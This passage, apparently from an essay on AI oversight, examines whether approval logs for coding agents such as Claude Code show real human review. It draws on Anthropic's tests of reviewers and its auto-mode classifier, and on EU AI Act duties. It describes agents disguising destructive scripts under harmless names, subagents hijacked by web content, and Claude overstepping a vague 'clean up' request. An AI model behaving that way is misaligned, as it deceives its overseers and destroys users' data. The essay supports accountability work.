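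A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 percent of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 percent of them. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may reject plans more often because a plan is easier to judge than a single command, or because they disagree with the approach rather than see a danger.

Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50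 or more prompts.

The company also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides instead of the user. It blocked 937 of them, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, and 110 got past both. If the testers had behaved the same way with the classifier in place, their reviews would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

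Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and paid testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. People might do better when a mistake would wipe out a month of their work. Even so, the drop over a session means that the three-hundredth "allow" in a long approval log may be much weaker evidence of oversight than the third.

In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. "Approved" in a log may now mean that a classifier allowed the action, or that a user had set a rule in advance. Almost half of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An auditor who counted every permitted action as a human decision would greatly overstate human oversight, so an approval record has to show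 whether a person, a rule or a classifier allowed the action.

### Two reviewers with 930 approvals each

Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, each review 1,000 requests from an agent, of which 20 are harmful. Each approves 930 and refuses 70.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 930 | 930 |
| Harmful requests refused | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 60 of 980 | 70 of 980 |
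| Harmful requests approved | 10 | 20 |

Both have an approval rate of 93 percent, but their over-reliance rates are 50 and 100 percent. An auditor couldn't tell them apart from the counts alone, as with the two police officers who each accepted 90 suggestions.

Ben's refusals could easily be random. Someone who refused 70 of the 1,000 requests without reading any would miss all 20 harmful ones about 23 percent of the time (0.93^20 ≈ 0.23). The chance of catching 10 or more that way is less than one in a million, so Ana must have used some information about the requests.

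An auditor has to know which requests were harmful to see this difference. Sometimes the outcome makes this obvious, as when an approved command wipes a database. But an approved request can do damage that nobody notices for months, and a refused request has no outcome, so someone would need to examine a sample of both approved and refused requests.

A reviewer can notice only what appears on the screen. An agent can write a script that deletes customer records, save it as "cleanup", and then ask permission to run "cleanup". Anthropic designed its classifier to assess the contents of such a script rather than the command that starts it, but a person who sees only the file name can't do the same. If the log preserves exactly what appeared on the screen, an auditor can judge whether the approval was careless or whether the screen gave no reviewer enough information to spot the problem.

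Response times can disprove oversight more easily than they can prove it. If Ben answered all 1,000 requests in 40 minutes, he spent an average of 2.4 seconds on each, which isn't enough to read a long command. If Ana took a minute over each one, she may have been reading carefully or doing something else.

A written correction is stronger evidence of human oversight than a long pause. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose recording approvals, overrides and corrections alongside the agent's actions. In their sample log, an agent drafts an e-mail and waits for approval, a person replies that the event date should be October 31, and the agent starts a new draft. The person had probably read at least part of the e-mail. The example illustrates the proposal but doesn't test how well it works.

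An employer can also plant harmful requests that never run, as Anthropic did in its study, and count how many the reviewer catches. This gives the most direct evidence, but estimating one reviewer's catch rate takes many tests. If Ana caught 10 of 20 planted requests, her true rate could plausibly be from 30 to 70 percent. If she caught 50 of 100, the range would be about 40 to 60 percent. Tests should come both early and late in a session, because the paid testers' attention faded quickly. Reviewers who know that some requests are planted may pay more attention. That would be useful if the employer kept testing, but the results would be misleading if it tested only before an audit.

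### Oversight without approving each step

Some people oversee an agent by watching it and stepping in, and the log may then contain no approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found signs of this among Claude Code users. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40 percent. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions.

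Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise but have not stopped, and that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". This definition is sensible and close to the purpose of Article 14, but the figures are weaker evidence of such oversight than they appear. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident than others from the start, and an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), but in 17 percent of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had already received enough help.

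A lack of interruptions is even harder to interpret. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January the longest 0.1 percent ran for more than 45 minutes. A user who typed nothing during such a turn might have watched every step and found nothing wrong, or might not have been watching.

The provider has even less information about agents that other companies build on its models. Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of individual tool calls came from agents that appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same session. A customer's staff may also review the work later in a system that Anthropic can't observe. The provider's log may therefore not reliably show whether anyone supervised an agent,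 even though it is often the best record of what the agent did.

### Whether approval records shift the blame

Detailed approval records may help companies blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

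An approval record makes it easy to blame the person who approved a harmful action, because it attaches a name and a time to that action. If Ben approves a command that deletes a customer database, his employer can point to his click and investigate no further. Yet in Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command. When so many people make the same mistake, the way the company presents the requests is a more likely cause than any one person's carelessness.

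The same log can also be evidence against the employer. Suppose it records that Ben received 1,000 requests in one shift, his screen displayed only the first line of each command, and a manager had overruled his last three refusals. Once Article 26 applies, such a log from a high-risk system would be strong evidence that the company hadn't given Ben the authority and support he needed. But the company normally decides what the log records, and it has little reason to include workloads or overruled refusals. Elish's objection holds if the log contains only names and clicks.

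The AI Act only partly addresses this. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many requests overseers get in an hour. Ben could understand automation bias well and still have only 2.4 seconds for each request.

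A fuller record also has a drawback for Ben, since his employer could use the timings to monitor him. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers will have to tell workers before subjecting them to a high-risk system at work. It's not clear that this covers someone who checks the system's output. An employer who punished every missed error would also give reviewers a reason to refuse almost everything, so a fair assessment has to count wrongly refused requests too.

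Ben also needs a chance to respond, as in Kun's account of accountability. He might explain that he had asked for more time, or that a colleague had told him to approve anything labelled "cleanup", neither of which would be in the agent's log.

### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the housing analyst asks an agent to "tidy up the survey folder". The agent decides that last year's files are clutter and tells a subagent (another agent it starts to do part of the work) to delete them. The subagent's log contains a clear instruction and a successful deletion. A reviewer who read only that log would conclude that the subagent had done what someone told it to do, although the analyst never mentioned deleting anything.

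Anthropic describes this problem in Claude Code. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks each task when the main agent hands it over, while it is still recognisable as the agent's own choice. It checks again when the subagent finishes, because a web page or file may have hijacked the subagent. If the second check finds a problem, the main agent gets the results with a warning.

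Even a reader with the whole history can mistake a vague request for permission. In Anthropic's test, its classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. An auditor reading the log months later could easily make the same mistake.

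A reviewer tracing responsibility through a delegation needs to know what each person or agent asked for and what they had the power to permit. Kainan and Hershman's format covers some of this.

| What the log should preserve | What a reviewer could learn in the example | Kainan and Hershman's format |
|---|---|---|
| The session that started this one | The analyst's agent started the subagent | Optional field |
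| The original request, word for word | The analyst asked only for tidying | In the parent session's log |
| Who or what gave each instruction | The agent, not the analyst, chose deletion | No dedicated field |
| The permissions passed on, with their limits | The subagent could delete files without asking | No dedicated field |
| Each approval, with the text shown and the times | Whether anyone saw the list of files first | Names of reviewers only, optional |
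| The accountable owner | Who has to answer for the result | Required field |

With all of this, a reviewer could see that the analyst gave a vague instruction, that the agent turned it into a deletion, and that whoever set the permissions had let subagents delete files without approval. The analyst might deserve some criticism, but the person who set the permissions probably deserves more, because a vague request to tidy up is easy to foresee. The agent can't be penalised, so the trail has to identify a responsible person or organisation. The required owner field helps with that, though a company could fill it automatically with the name of whoever started the session, even if that person had no say over the permissions.

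These fields work best when each agent has one parent. Kainan and Hershman note that OpenAI described the agents in the July 2026 incident as taking up goals from one another. A reviewer could have used a parent-session field to trace each agent to the test that started it, but not to the message that changed its goal. For agents that can communicate, the log also needs to record each message an agent receives and its sender, so that a reviewer can find where a new goal came from.
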